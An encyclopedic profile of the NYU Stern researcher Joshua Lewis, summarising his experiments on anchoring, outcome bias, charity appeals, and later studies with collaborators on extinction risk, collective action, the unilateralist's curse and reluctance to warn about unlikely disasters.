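# Joshua Lewis: career and research on judgment, catastrophic risk and beliefs about AI

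## Career, training and early research on judgment

Joshua Lewis is an assistant professor of marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business. He runs experiments on how people judge chances, outcomes and risks, nearly always with co-authors. His early work dealt with raffles, basketball scores and charity appeals. His later studies deal with global disasters and, in a few cases, artificial intelligence.

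The field is judgment and decision making, the branch of psychology that tests how people estimate, choose and take risks. Its researchers often compare what people do with a standard. For risky choices, the usual standard is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $30 on heads and costs $10 on tails has an expected value of $10, so it is a good bet for anyone who can afford to lose $10. If someone takes the bet and loses, other people tend to think worse of the decision than if the coin had come up heads, although the bettor knew the same things in both cases. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and people also show it when judging their own decisions.

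Lewis's CV from July 2018 lists a first-class degree in economics from the University of Warwick (2008 to 2011) and a doctorate in Operations, Information and Decisions, begun in 2015, at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In a CV from March 2025, Lewis (2025) names Joseph Simmons as advisor and Deborah Small and Alice Moon as members of the dissertation committee. Simmons and Small also co-authored some of Lewis's main early papers. Lewis's thesis, *The Psychology Of Improvements* (2021), is about how people decide whether to pay for a better chance of success.

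Lewis began the NYU post in July 2020, and in August 2026 the school's faculty page, NYU Stern's *Joshua Lewis*, still listed the title as assistant professor of marketing. A psychologist of risk can fit in a marketing department because marketing scholars study how people weigh prices, respond to appeals and spend money on uncertain things, and business schools often hire experimenters to do this research. Lewis teaches the introductory marketing course to undergraduates and publishes in both psychology and marketing journals.

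Lewis won the Society for Judgment and Decision Making's Hillel Einhorn New Investigator Award in 2019 for the research on prospective outcome bias described below. In 2020, "People Think Off the Margin", which Lewis wrote with Beidi Hu, won the Association for Consumer Research's Franco Nicosia Best Paper Award. The paper, still unpublished in March 2025, is about people's preference for improving outcomes that are already more valuable.

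### Numbers that pull on judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates that are too close to a number one has just considered. It is one of the best-established effects in psychology, but its cause is still disputed. One account is that people adjust step by step from the starting number and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Another is that considering a small number makes larger numbers seem even larger, so someone who has been thinking about 15 pounds finds 1,000 pounds too high an estimate for a giraffe's weight. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) proposed a simpler explanation, that people dislike making adjustments that feel extreme.

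To test this, they had to make the same adjustment feel more or less extreme without giving away anything about the right answer, so they set arbitrary limits on how far people could adjust. In the fifth of seven experiments, 1,165 people saw an expert forecast of the total points in upcoming basketball games and then made their own. Each person could move away from the expert forecast by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their phone number. The limits ran from 6 to 15, and everyone knew they were arbitrary. Of the people with a limit of 6, 44% moved the full 6 points, while 57% of those with a limit of 15 moved at least 6 points.

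The bonus scheme makes the result more convincing because it encouraged the opposite. Participants earned money when they came as close to the true score as their limit allowed. A person with a limit of 6 who moved the full 6 points won if the true score was at that point or anywhere beyond it, while a person with a limit of 15 who moved 6 points won only if the guess was exactly right. People with the limit of 6 therefore had more reason to go to 6, but fewer of them did.

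Perhaps, though, people were anchoring on the ends of the permitted range. In the sixth experiment, all 1,186 participants saw the same row of numbers, and only the buttons under the numbers differed. With a limit of 5 points, 19% moved at least 5 points, compared with 39% when the limit was 14. Careless clicking could account for part of that gap, since a careless click is much more likely to land five or more points away with 29 buttons than with 11. The seventh experiment avoids this problem because it set no limit. In it, 1,232 people forecast the number of hits in baseball games after first answering whether the total would fall within a certain distance of the expert's figure. They moved 2.82 hits on average after a question about a distance of 1 hit, and 4.03 after a question about 9 hits. Some of them may simply have anchored on the distance in the question. Lewis and colleagues claim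 only that a dislike of extremes is one cause of anchoring, and allow that other causes may also contribute. Lewis and Celia Gaertig designed and ran the studies, Lewis analysed the data, and all three authors wrote the paper, which *Psychological Science* published in 2019.

The price of a good deed can also affect how much people give. In *Ineffective Altruism*, a working paper, Lewis and Small (2019) observed that charities like to advertise what a single unit of help costs, such as $2 for a mosquito net, to show donors how far their money goes. In the first study, they asked 389 people to imagine meeting a fundraiser for an anti-malaria charity at a train station. The leaflet gave the cost of a net as a whole number of dollars between $1 and $10, chosen at random for each participant. A quarter of the participants said they would give exactly the cost of one net, and only 3% said they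 would give the cost of two.

Donors therefore give less when nets are cheap, even though each dollar then protects more people. The overall correlation between the price of a net and the size of the gift was modest (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking), and the gifts in this study were hypothetical. A follow-up tested whether the price was acting as an ordinary anchor. Lewis and Small showed everyone a table of the same ten donation amounts, $1 to $10, and varied only whether a whole net cost $3 or $8. People still gave less when the net was cheaper, so it seems that they were aiming to provide one net and used the table to find the amount needed. In later studies with real donations, the pattern disappeared when the appeal stated how many items, such as meals or measles vaccines, a given sum would buy instead of the price of each one.

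The published version, *Hitting the Target but Missing the Point* (Lewis and Small, 2025), focuses instead on what price a charity should advertise to raise the most money. A low price leads people to give less, and a high one deters some from giving at all. Lewis and Small advise quoting a cost at or just below what the donor already considers a reasonable gift. Their evidence is two online studies with 1,711 people and an experiment in a US non-profit's mailing appeal, with a sample of 141,161. The experiment showed the damage from setting the target too high. The advice is useful to fundraisers, but they pursue a narrower goal here than in the working paper, where they argued that society does better when money goes to the most cost-effective charities, whoever raises it.

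### Paying to improve the odds

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of winning $10 and can pay to raise it to 20%. That increase adds $1 of expected value, as would an increase from 80% to 90%. Someone who goes by expected value will therefore pay up to $1 in either case. Risk aversion hardly changes this when the stakes are small, because in both cases the extra ten percentage points turn a loss into a win one time in ten.

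In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2019) tested whether people would rather buy an improvement to a low chance of success or to a high one. They expected people to prefer improving the low chance, because going from 10% to 20% doubles it, while a person at 80% can easily decide that no more effort is needed. A single pilot study found the opposite. At the end of the paper they wrote that they had been "extremely wrong", and all nine of its experiments fit the pilot's result.

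Their explanation extends outcome bias to decisions not yet made. If people know they judge decisions by how things turn out, they may choose whatever they expect to feel good about afterwards, even when the choice will not have caused the result. Someone who pays the fee and wins will feel that it was justified, although the prize would very probably have come anyway, while someone who pays and loses will feel the cost. Winning is likely at 90% but not at 20%, so the fee looks less painful at 90%.

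Lewis and Simmons wrote this as a weighted average:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (gain in expected value) + w × (final expected value)

The weight a person puts on the final chances is w, which lies between 0 and 1. When w is zero, the formula reduces to expected value. If w is 0.2, to take an illustrative value, going from 80% to 90% on a $10 prize is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9, or $2.60, and going from 10% to 20% is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2, or $1.20. Both are more than the $1 that the improvement adds in expected value. Taken literally, the formula also implies that people would pay a lot for a vanishingly small improvement. Lewis and Simmons concede this and suggest that w shrinks toward zero as the improvement does.

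The theory depends on people judging a costly decision by an outcome that the decision did not affect, and the first experiment tested whether they do. Each of 403 online participants imagined holding raffle numbers for a $200 gift card and buying ten more for $10. The winning number was always 50. Half the participants started with numbers 1 to 60, so they would have won without the purchase. The others started with 1 to 30 and bought 31 to 40, so they lost either way. The winners rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7, and the losers rated it 3.18.

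In the second experiment, 158 people in a laboratory could improve their chances of winning small prizes by repeatedly typing the letters "ab". Typing them 110 times raised the chance of winning a $5 gift card either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. One of the draws then took place for real. The odds that a person agreed to type were about 3.5 times as high when the chance was already high. The same preference appeared when people had to turn down a bonus to avoid a drop in their chances, and when a computer picked the probabilities at random.

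The effect was also clear in imagined decisions with higher stakes, though much weaker than for snacks and gift cards. In one scenario, a start-up could add an awkward new service to raise its chance of investment from 5% to 12%, or from 88% to 95%. In another, a company could lobby to cut the chance of a harmful regulation from 96% to 81%, or from 19% to 4%. Across eight such scenarios, with 422 participants, the odds of acting were about 1.5 times as high when the chances were favourable.

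Regret could also explain the preference. In the typing task, people who typed and lost learned that their effort had been wasted, while people who typed and won could tell themselves that it had helped. Those with poor chances might have declined to type in order to avoid the bad news. Lewis and Simmons therefore ran the task again with 181 people and promised to tell all of them whether their decision had affected the draw. People with better chances were still more likely to type, with odds about 2.1 times as high, so regret cannot fully explain the preference. The drop from 3.5 in the earlier experiment is consistent with regret explaining part of it, but the two experiments used different participants and the margins of error overlap.

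Or perhaps people are just more sensitive to differences among high probabilities. If so, when they buy tickets outright, the gap between what they pay for an 80% ticket and a 90% ticket should also be wider than the gap between a 10% ticket and a 20% ticket. With real money at stake, 140 participants priced both high-chance and low-chance tickets, as well as improvements to chances they already had. They paid about 45 cents more to improve a high chance than a low one. When they priced the tickets separately, the corresponding difference was only about 6 cents, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is perhaps the paper's most important result, because it separates how people value a chance from how they value a change in a chance they already have.

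Two more experiments provide evidence about the mechanism. Among 373 people who read scenarios like the start-up's, those who expected to feel much better about acting after a success than after a failure had the strongest preference for improving good chances, and those who expected no difference had no such preference. This correlation between answers in one survey supports the theory but does not prove it. In the last experiment, 114 people could type to add 25 percentage points to their chance of a small prize or 5 percentage points to their chance of a prize five times as large, so the gain in expected value was the same. The odds of typing were about 2.4 times as high for the large prize, which fits the formula because the large prize had the higher final expected value.

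Lewis and Simmons suggest that the bias may help explain why people overspend on insurance or queue to vote for a candidate who is sure to win. They offer these explanations as ideas for future work, and none of the nine experiments tests them.

In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) use that name for the habit of judging an improvement to a project mainly by what it does for the least likely of the events the project requires. Suppose a project needs two independent parts to work, with chances of 50% and 80%, so the chance that both work is 40%. Adding 10 percentage points to the weaker part raises that chance to 48% (60% × 80%), while adding 20 points to the stronger part raises it to 50% (50% × 100%). A manager who focuses on the weaker part may well choose the first improvement, though the second is better.

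The habit is partly sensible. In the example, each percentage point added to the weaker part raises the overall chance by 0.8 of a point, compared with only 0.5 for the stronger part. Daniel Feiler, who, like Ron Adner, teaches at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, said in the school's *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins* that people are right about this but "use that logic like a sledgehammer".

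People preferred to improve the weaker of two chances when both had to succeed, though here too the researchers had first predicted that they would choose whichever improvement had the bigger number. In the first of nine experiments, 252 people could type to improve one of two chances, both of which had to succeed for them to win a bonus. Either improvement raised the overall chance of winning equally, but people agreed to type 59% of the time for the weaker chance and 49% of the time for the stronger. In the second experiment, the same amount of typing raised the overall chance more when it went towards the stronger chance, and people still chose that option less often. The preference persisted, at about 5 percentage points, when the screen displayed the overall chance of winning. In a scenario about self-driving cars, 87% of 67 managers put their resources into the weaker component.

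These figures come from people who passed checks on attention and understanding, which excluded many participants. Lewis and colleagues aimed to recruit 600 people for the second experiment and kept 248. They found that some of the people they excluded leaned toward the stronger chance, apparently because its number was bigger. With nobody excluded for inattention or misunderstanding, the bias remained statistically significant in every experiment except the second and third. The finding that people passed up the better option comes from the second experiment, so it holds for attentive participants but may not hold for people in general.

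The two biases can coexist, even though one draws people to good chances and the other to bad ones. In the first worst-first experiment, both improvements led to about the same overall chance of winning, so someone who cared only about the likely outcome would have had no reason to prefer either. In both lines of research, people also treat a risk they already have differently from one they are thinking of taking on. In an experiment with 840 people, one group chose between improving a weaker and a stronger chance, and 64% chose the weaker. The other group faced the same choice presented as two separate lotteries and split evenly. Prospective outcome bias likewise nearly disappeared when people priced separate tickets.

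Lewis, Feiler and Adner end by discussing humanity's long-run survival, which depends on getting past several threats, including pandemics, nuclear conflict and misaligned artificial intelligence. They suggest that policymakers who attend to the worst threat first may neglect others that are easier to reduce. No policymaker took part in the experiments. Threats of this kind became a main subject of Lewis's later work.

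## The turn to catastrophic risk

Lewis's CV of July 2018 listed a working paper on "ineffective altruism", the research on donors and mosquito nets. The CV of March 2025 lists global catastrophic risk (the risk of harm on a worldwide scale) as one of three research interests, alongside consumer behaviour and consumer judgment under uncertainty. It also lists talks at Oxford University's Global Priorities Conference in 2023 and 2024. Its unfinished papers still include work on older subjects, such as free products and how consumers respond when raters disagree.

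Between the two CVs, Lewis received a grant from within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $45,000 to Lewis for six months of academic research into promoting the movement's principles. One topic on Lewis's research agenda was people's aversion to projects with a high expected value but a low probability of having any impact. Preventing rare disasters is such a project, since most of the disasters it guards against would not have happened anyway. The fund's managers also wrote that Lewis hoped to build a network of academics in psychology and related fields. Some managers mainly liked the research itself, while others also liked the prospect of drawing in more academics.

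Lewis's CV lists a $45,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021. This is almost certainly the same money, since the amount and year match. A secondary database lists a different gift, $300,000 in January 2021, also for research on promoting effective altruism. That gift is not on Lewis's CV or in the fund's report, where the off-cycle grants from December 2020 and January 2021 both went to High Impact Athletes, a charity that raises donations from professional athletes. If someone did make the $300,000 gift, it was separate from the $45,000.

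Lewis's most frequent collaborator on risk is Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and later moved to Cambridge. Caviola had also studied donors, and he and the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene had received $27,000 for research on effective giving, according to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020). The Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, used philosophy, economics and psychology to study the questions that matter most to people trying to do the most good. It issued working papers by its own staff and by outsiders. Lewis co-wrote five of the eight psychology papers on catastrophic risk and the long-term future in its final publication list, all with Caviola.

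### How likely extinction would have to be

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. Matthew Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Geoffrey Goodwin asked ordinary people about extinction and how much society should do to prevent it. Their paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in February 2026. Coleman, the lead author, was at Northeastern University when the institute issued the first version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, in 2024. Goodwin is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania.

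The five studies had 2,147 participants from online panels, 143 of them in China and the rest in the United States. About two-thirds of those asked said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 6% and 9% said it would be good. The researchers also asked how likely people thought it was. One version of the question defined extinction as "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The median American answer was 5%. The Chinese median was 15%, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

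Those numbers are high, but experts give similar ones. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate for this century was 6%. Lay estimates probably depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In an earlier study, researchers asked people when humanity would die out, and only 3.1% gave a time frame of 100 years or less.

The researchers then asked how high the chance of extinction this century would need to be before governments and society should put preventing it ahead of everything else. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Seven in ten Americans set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they did not want extinction prevention to come first. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they put extinction prevention sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness,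 and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Still, the median participant in the first American survey guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and thought it should spend 11%.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. The researchers expected the contrast to help people see how much larger a disaster extinction would be, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when people chose between spending limited resources on extinction risks and on each of five current issues, the two groups answered almost identically.

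The other attempt was a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. In one example, an unlikely volcanic eruption could kill so many people that preparing for it was worth the cost. Most people learned the method, and 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The lesson didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. As a result, more of them ended up believing that the risk was too small to come first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

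Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the expected-value experiment. Both groups were Americans from the same online panel, surveyed two months apart about the same five issues. Differences in the wording or order of the questions probably explain this gap of more than a point, which is far larger than the effect of either attempt at persuasion.

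A 30% threshold is not necessarily a mistake, because expected value does not supply a correct number to compare it with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a billion dollars could cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, before counting anyone not yet born. A cut from 30% to 29.99% would save just as many. If the money bought no reduction, it would be wasted even at 30%. As with Lewis's raffle tickets, the size of the change is what matters, but the survey question was about the starting level. Someone who doubts that governments can do much about extinction could reasonably set a very high threshold. In the first American survey, 92% of participants agreed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they could still think the money would do more good elsewhere.

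People can also defend a high threshold on moral grounds, if they think that relieving present suffering comes before protecting people who do not yet exist. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this view rigorously. Some older evidence suggests that people give little extra weight to the loss of the future. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, who wanted extinction prevented but did not regard it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors to recover. However, in an undated poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a population of a million lasting 300,000 years to a population of a billion lasting 300 years, with total numbers and happiness held equal.

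In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the usual appeal to future generations goes too far, because it would justify reducing extinction risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think democratic governments cannot act on that argument, but can justify preventing catastrophes through ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Someone who accepts this could want far more spending on extinction risk and still rank healthcare above it, much as the survey participants did.

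The 30% figure may not reflect a settled judgment. Adding one question about a city halved people's thresholds. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but 71% gave thresholds that implied it should not be, so at least a third of participants must have given both answers. A high threshold is defensible, but many of these people had probably not thought about the number before being asked.

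### Whether one person makes a difference

Participants in the extinction study also rated who could meaningfully reduce the risk, giving governments 5.78 out of 7 and ordinary citizens 3.04. Those ratings are reasonable for extinction, but Lewis and Caviola suspected that people misjudge individual effort in general. They studied this with the marketing scholar Shalena Srna and three other co-authors.

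In a collective action problem, everyone does what suits them and everyone ends up worse off. This is usually explained by selfishness, but Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024), in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, proposed that people also get the facts wrong. Across nine experiments, people often thought an action was worthwhile when many people took it but not when one person did, even if the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. Lewis and colleagues concluded that people underestimate what an individual contributes because it looks negligible beside a much larger problem. If they are right, even people who want to help others will make choices that do more harm than good, such as driving when they should walk.

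The preprint *Does One Person Make a Difference?* appears to be a revision of this work, with 13 experiments and 8,402 participants. In its example, people might believe that cleaner air outweighs the inconvenience of walking to work when 10,000 people leave their cars at home, but not when one person does. This pattern, called the many-one effect, appeared among adults and children, individualist and collectivist populations, elected policymakers, and lawyers and judges. It also appeared when participants decided how other people should spend real bonus payments.

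Treating the two cases differently can be reasonable. If pollution does harm only above a certain level, removing one car may achieve nothing while removing 10,000 achieves a lot. Several experiments therefore used scenarios designed to rule out such reasons, for example by making each additional person's contribution smaller than the last. The first person to walk then does the most good, so individual action should look better than mass action, but the effect persisted.

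The preprint also explains the effect differently. People can compare the pollution from 10,000 cars with a city's total pollution, so the benefit of removing that many cars feels much larger than the benefit of removing one. They have no such total for lost time, so 10,000 people's inconvenience does not feel 10,000 times as bad as one person's. If people neglect the inconvenience when the crowd is large, they may approve of mass action too readily, and their judgment of the lone walker could be accurate. The experiments establish that people apply different standards to one person and to many, but the 2024 version's claim that people underestimate individual impact is only one interpretation of that result.

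In March 2025 the paper was under revision for the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, which had published the research on prospective outcome bias.

### When one decision is enough

Sometimes one person or team can make a decision for everyone, however cautious the others are. For example, a team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although others might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

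Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that if any one of several well-meaning people can bring about an event, and each acts on personal judgment, the event will happen too often, because the most optimistic of them decides. Suppose five people can each release something harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. With 20 people the chance of release is 88%. If the five had to take a majority vote instead, they would approve the release less than 1% of the time.

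The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same misleading report, they would tend to be wrong together, and the risk would be closer to 10%. Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse deserves most attention with new technologies, in under-regulated areas, and where there is a small chance of an extremely bad outcome, as with experiments that alter flu viruses.

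Some critics doubt that the curse does much damage in practice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that pressures such as conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone. If these pressures make people too timid, a push towards acting alone could bring them closer to doing so as often as they should, a possibility that Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues instead that people who reason about one another's decisions will sometimes hold back even when their own impression is favourable. Both objections depend on how people behave, which an experiment can test.

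Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight main experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary ones with 847. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. In every case, the people who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. Participants often imposed the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. This behaviour produces the curse. The conclusion draws on all the experiments, so it does not measure how AI researchers in particular behave.

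One of the games shows how the mistake arises. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a computer model of the game in 2025, using approximations of the experimental data. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if any player insists on it, and otherwise opens A. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one box and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the clue is correct. Players have to decide how reliable a clue must be before they insist on B.

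A player alone should follow any clue that is more likely right than wrong. In a group, a player's vote for B matters only when nobody else has insisted on B, which suggests that the prize is in A. So the bigger the group, the more certain a player should be before voting for B. In Baldava's model, the best threshold is about 75% for three players, 90% for ten and 98% for a hundred. But the players' average threshold hardly changes with group size. With a one-cent prize, it is about 76% in a group of three and 78% in a group of a hundred.

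Three players therefore do about as well as they can. A hundred players do very badly, because someone nearly always has a misleading clue that looks reliable enough. If they all used the 78% threshold, they would open box B in almost every round and find the prize about half the time. One player following one clue would find it about 75% of the time, so the group does worse than any member would alone. If everyone held out for 98%, the group would succeed in well over 90% of rounds.

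Fear of blame has the opposite effect. Lewis and colleagues found that people sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable because they don't want to be solely responsible if it unexpectedly turns out badly. Lewis and Caviola discuss a related worry about blame in their work on why people hesitate to warn of disasters. In Baldava's version of the game, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raises the average threshold by 4.4 percentage points. The size of the prize doesn't affect which box is the better bet, so a player who cared only about finding the prize would not change the threshold.

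Whether this caution helps depends on the size of the group. It raises the average threshold to about 80% with three players, which is above the best threshold, and to about 83% with a hundred, which is still 15 points too low. This fits the paper's general finding that people usually impose too often, and that fear of responsibility reduces the problem when only a few people can impose and they know the stakes are high. The same fear can also stop people from doing something useful. In the five-person example, if worry about blame halved each person's chance of wrongly approving the release, the group's risk would fall from 41% to 23%, but they would probably also approve fewer releases that deserved to go ahead.

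Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone defer to the group. Lewis and colleagues instead suggest limiting how many people can act. This relies less on individual judgment, which helps if people barely adjust to the size of the group, but it is harder to arrange when the means of acting are already widely available, as they are with a published genome. In March 2025 Lewis still listed *It Only Takes One* as a working paper, and the institute's final publication list gives no journal for it.

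## Why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters

Suppose a biologist believes there is a 5% chance that a deadly new virus will emerge within three years. Warning the government could save many lives, but the virus will probably never appear, and the biologist may then look like someone who wasted public money on a scare. People in Lewis's group games sometimes held back because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad result, and a similar fear could keep an expert quiet. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Crying wolf*, with ten studies and 5,342 participants. Their co-authors were Lewis and Christoph Winter, the latter of Harvard and the Mexican university ITAM. The Global Priorities Institute issued it as a working paper. Caviola's publication list still included it in May 2026, but Lewis's CV of March 2025 leaves it out.

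A warning about an unlikely disaster can have a high expected value if the harm would be huge. But the disaster usually won't happen, whether or not anyone prepares for it, and because of outcome bias people will then judge the warning by that outcome. People who could give a warning expect this, and some stay silent. Lewis's raffle experiments studied a similar effect, prospective outcome bias, in which people anticipated their own feelings rather than other people's judgments.

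*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing for disaster practitioners, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur after someone has warned of it. By that definition, about 95 of every 100 accurate warnings about 5% risks are false alarms. If an expert gives ten such warnings about unrelated dangers, there is about a 60% chance that none of the dangers will occur (0.95¹⁰). A warning can also look mistaken because it led people to prevent the disaster.

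### Warning under one's own name

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that a virus would emerge and kill millions of people. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Even if "millions" means only two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of most rich governments.

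Half the participants learned that everyone would know who had given the warning, and the other half that they would remain anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, people were less willing to warn publicly (4.56) than anonymously (5.25). They were also more concerned about blame when they would be named (4.12) than when they would be anonymous (2.90). Still, average willingness to warn publicly was above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards warning even then. Because everyone considered the same 5% risk, the result doesn't show whether the low probability mattered. People might prefer anonymity for any unwelcome announcement.

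Caviola and colleagues therefore varied the probability. They asked 539 Americans to imagine that they were about to warn society of a storm that could strike within three months, and to recommend that the government invest in limiting the harm. Some participants read that the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are nearly equal:

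0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Someone who goes by expected value should take the two storms about equally seriously. In the hypothetical scenario, participants would warn publicly by default but could give up a quarter of their monthly income to do it anonymously. When the storm was unlikely, they were more willing to pay (3.67 against 3.24) and feared blame more (4.39 against 3.65).

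The psychologists kept the expected deaths equal by making the unlikely storm a hundred times as deadly, so the two storms differed in both probability and death toll. Someone who warns that 100 million people may die is making a more startling claim and perhaps asking for more public money, and either could invite blame. Comparing a 1% and a 99% chance of the same storm would isolate the effect of probability, but then one warning would matter far more than the other. The matched design better tests whether people warn equally openly about equally important dangers, but it is weaker evidence that low probability itself causes the fear.

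The pattern also appeared among 381 people in China who answered a Mandarin version of the storm study. They were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely, and more concerned about blame. Caviola suggests that people in a more collectivist culture may care more about what others think, but wants more research. Another possible reason is that raising a public alarm in China can bring trouble with the authorities. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS.

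Elected officials in American local government showed a similar but small difference. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 of them to imagine that only they knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They would warn the public in a local newspaper article, which they could sign or publish anonymously. They favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.14 for the likely one. Since the lower average goes with the stronger preference for anonymity, higher scores presumably indicate a preference for signing. If so, officials in both groups leaned towards signing. Politicians often benefit from publicity, so they may be easier than most experts to persuade to sign such warnings.

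The participants closest to a real case were 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They considered risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, suffering by AI systems and catastrophes, and imagined warning society and the government about them over the next five years. One risk was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but only moderately severe, and both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for raising the unlikely risk (3.56 against 2.96). Some of this worry may have been about being seen as a member of one camp, rather than about being wrong, because AI catastrophe was a divisive subject in the field.

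### Whether audiences blame the warner

People who warn of a disaster are right to expect some blame if it doesn't happen. In another of the studies, people judged the decision to warn as less justifiable when the disaster had not happened than when it had. Judges and lawyers did the same, although their work often requires them to assess decisions by what people knew at the time.

Outsiders often cannot check an expert's evidence, so it is reasonable for them to trust the expert slightly less when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose an expert warns of a 5% risk, and a listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be reliable, meaning the risk really is 5%, or an alarmist, meaning it is zero. If nothing happens, the probability that the expert is reliable should fall only from 50% to 49%. After ten such warnings about separate risks, with no disasters, it would be 37%. If the expert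 had instead claimed a 95% chance, one warning without a disaster would lower it from 50% to 5%. A listener who mistakes a 5% warning for a confident prediction will therefore lose far too much trust. Kat Woods describes this mistake in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* and advises listeners to ask what probability the person giving the warning has in mind and whether it is high enough to justify precautions.

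Listeners may also reasonably object to the cost. If a $10 billion precaution would prevent $1 trillion of harm, the world should take it at any probability above 1%. But if a single country pays for it and would suffer only a tenth of the harm, the precaution is worth it for that country only when the probability is above 10%. Acting on a warning about a 5% risk could therefore benefit the world but cost that country more than it would save on average.

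The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that false alarms about bad weather made people only slightly less likely to follow later advice, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Telling people the probability of bad weather helped more than reducing false alarms. But snow and icy roads are common enough for people to learn how reliable a forecaster is, while an expert on new viruses may give only one major warning in a career.

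### Ways to make warning easier

Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. In Caviola's more detailed proposal, the institution running the system would keep only the expert's name secret. It would publish their estimate, arguments and evidence, along with information about their expertise and perhaps their type of employer.

The main difficulty with anonymous warnings is credibility, because outside an experiment readers cannot look up the warner's record or see whether the warner stands to gain. In the virus study, the psychologists assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so participants could stay anonymous without losing influence. An institution could check a warner's credentials privately and vouch for them, but in a small field even a short description might identify the person. Anonymity also protects careless warners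 from blame they deserve. Caviola acknowledges that such systems won't always be feasible and still need to be tested.

Julian Jamison suggested to Caviola that institutions could instead regularly ask experts to describe every risk they see, including speculative ones, with estimates and recommendations. Experts risk less by answering a routine question than by raising an alarm unprompted. But the answers would include many improbable dangers, and someone would have to decide which ones to fund. The experts' superiors would also have to want honest answers. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public and institutions assess risks, points out that other parts of an organisation may resent the attention and resources its safety team receives. It recommends designing institutions so that people cannot easily dismiss an unwelcome message, for example by denying hospital managers the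 power to overrule senior doctors on critical care.

Experts without such a system can say in their warning how unlikely the risk is. In another of the *Crying wolf* studies, participants who read about a risk that had not materialised found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had included a probability. *False alarms and near misses* also recommends including information about uncertainty in every warning.

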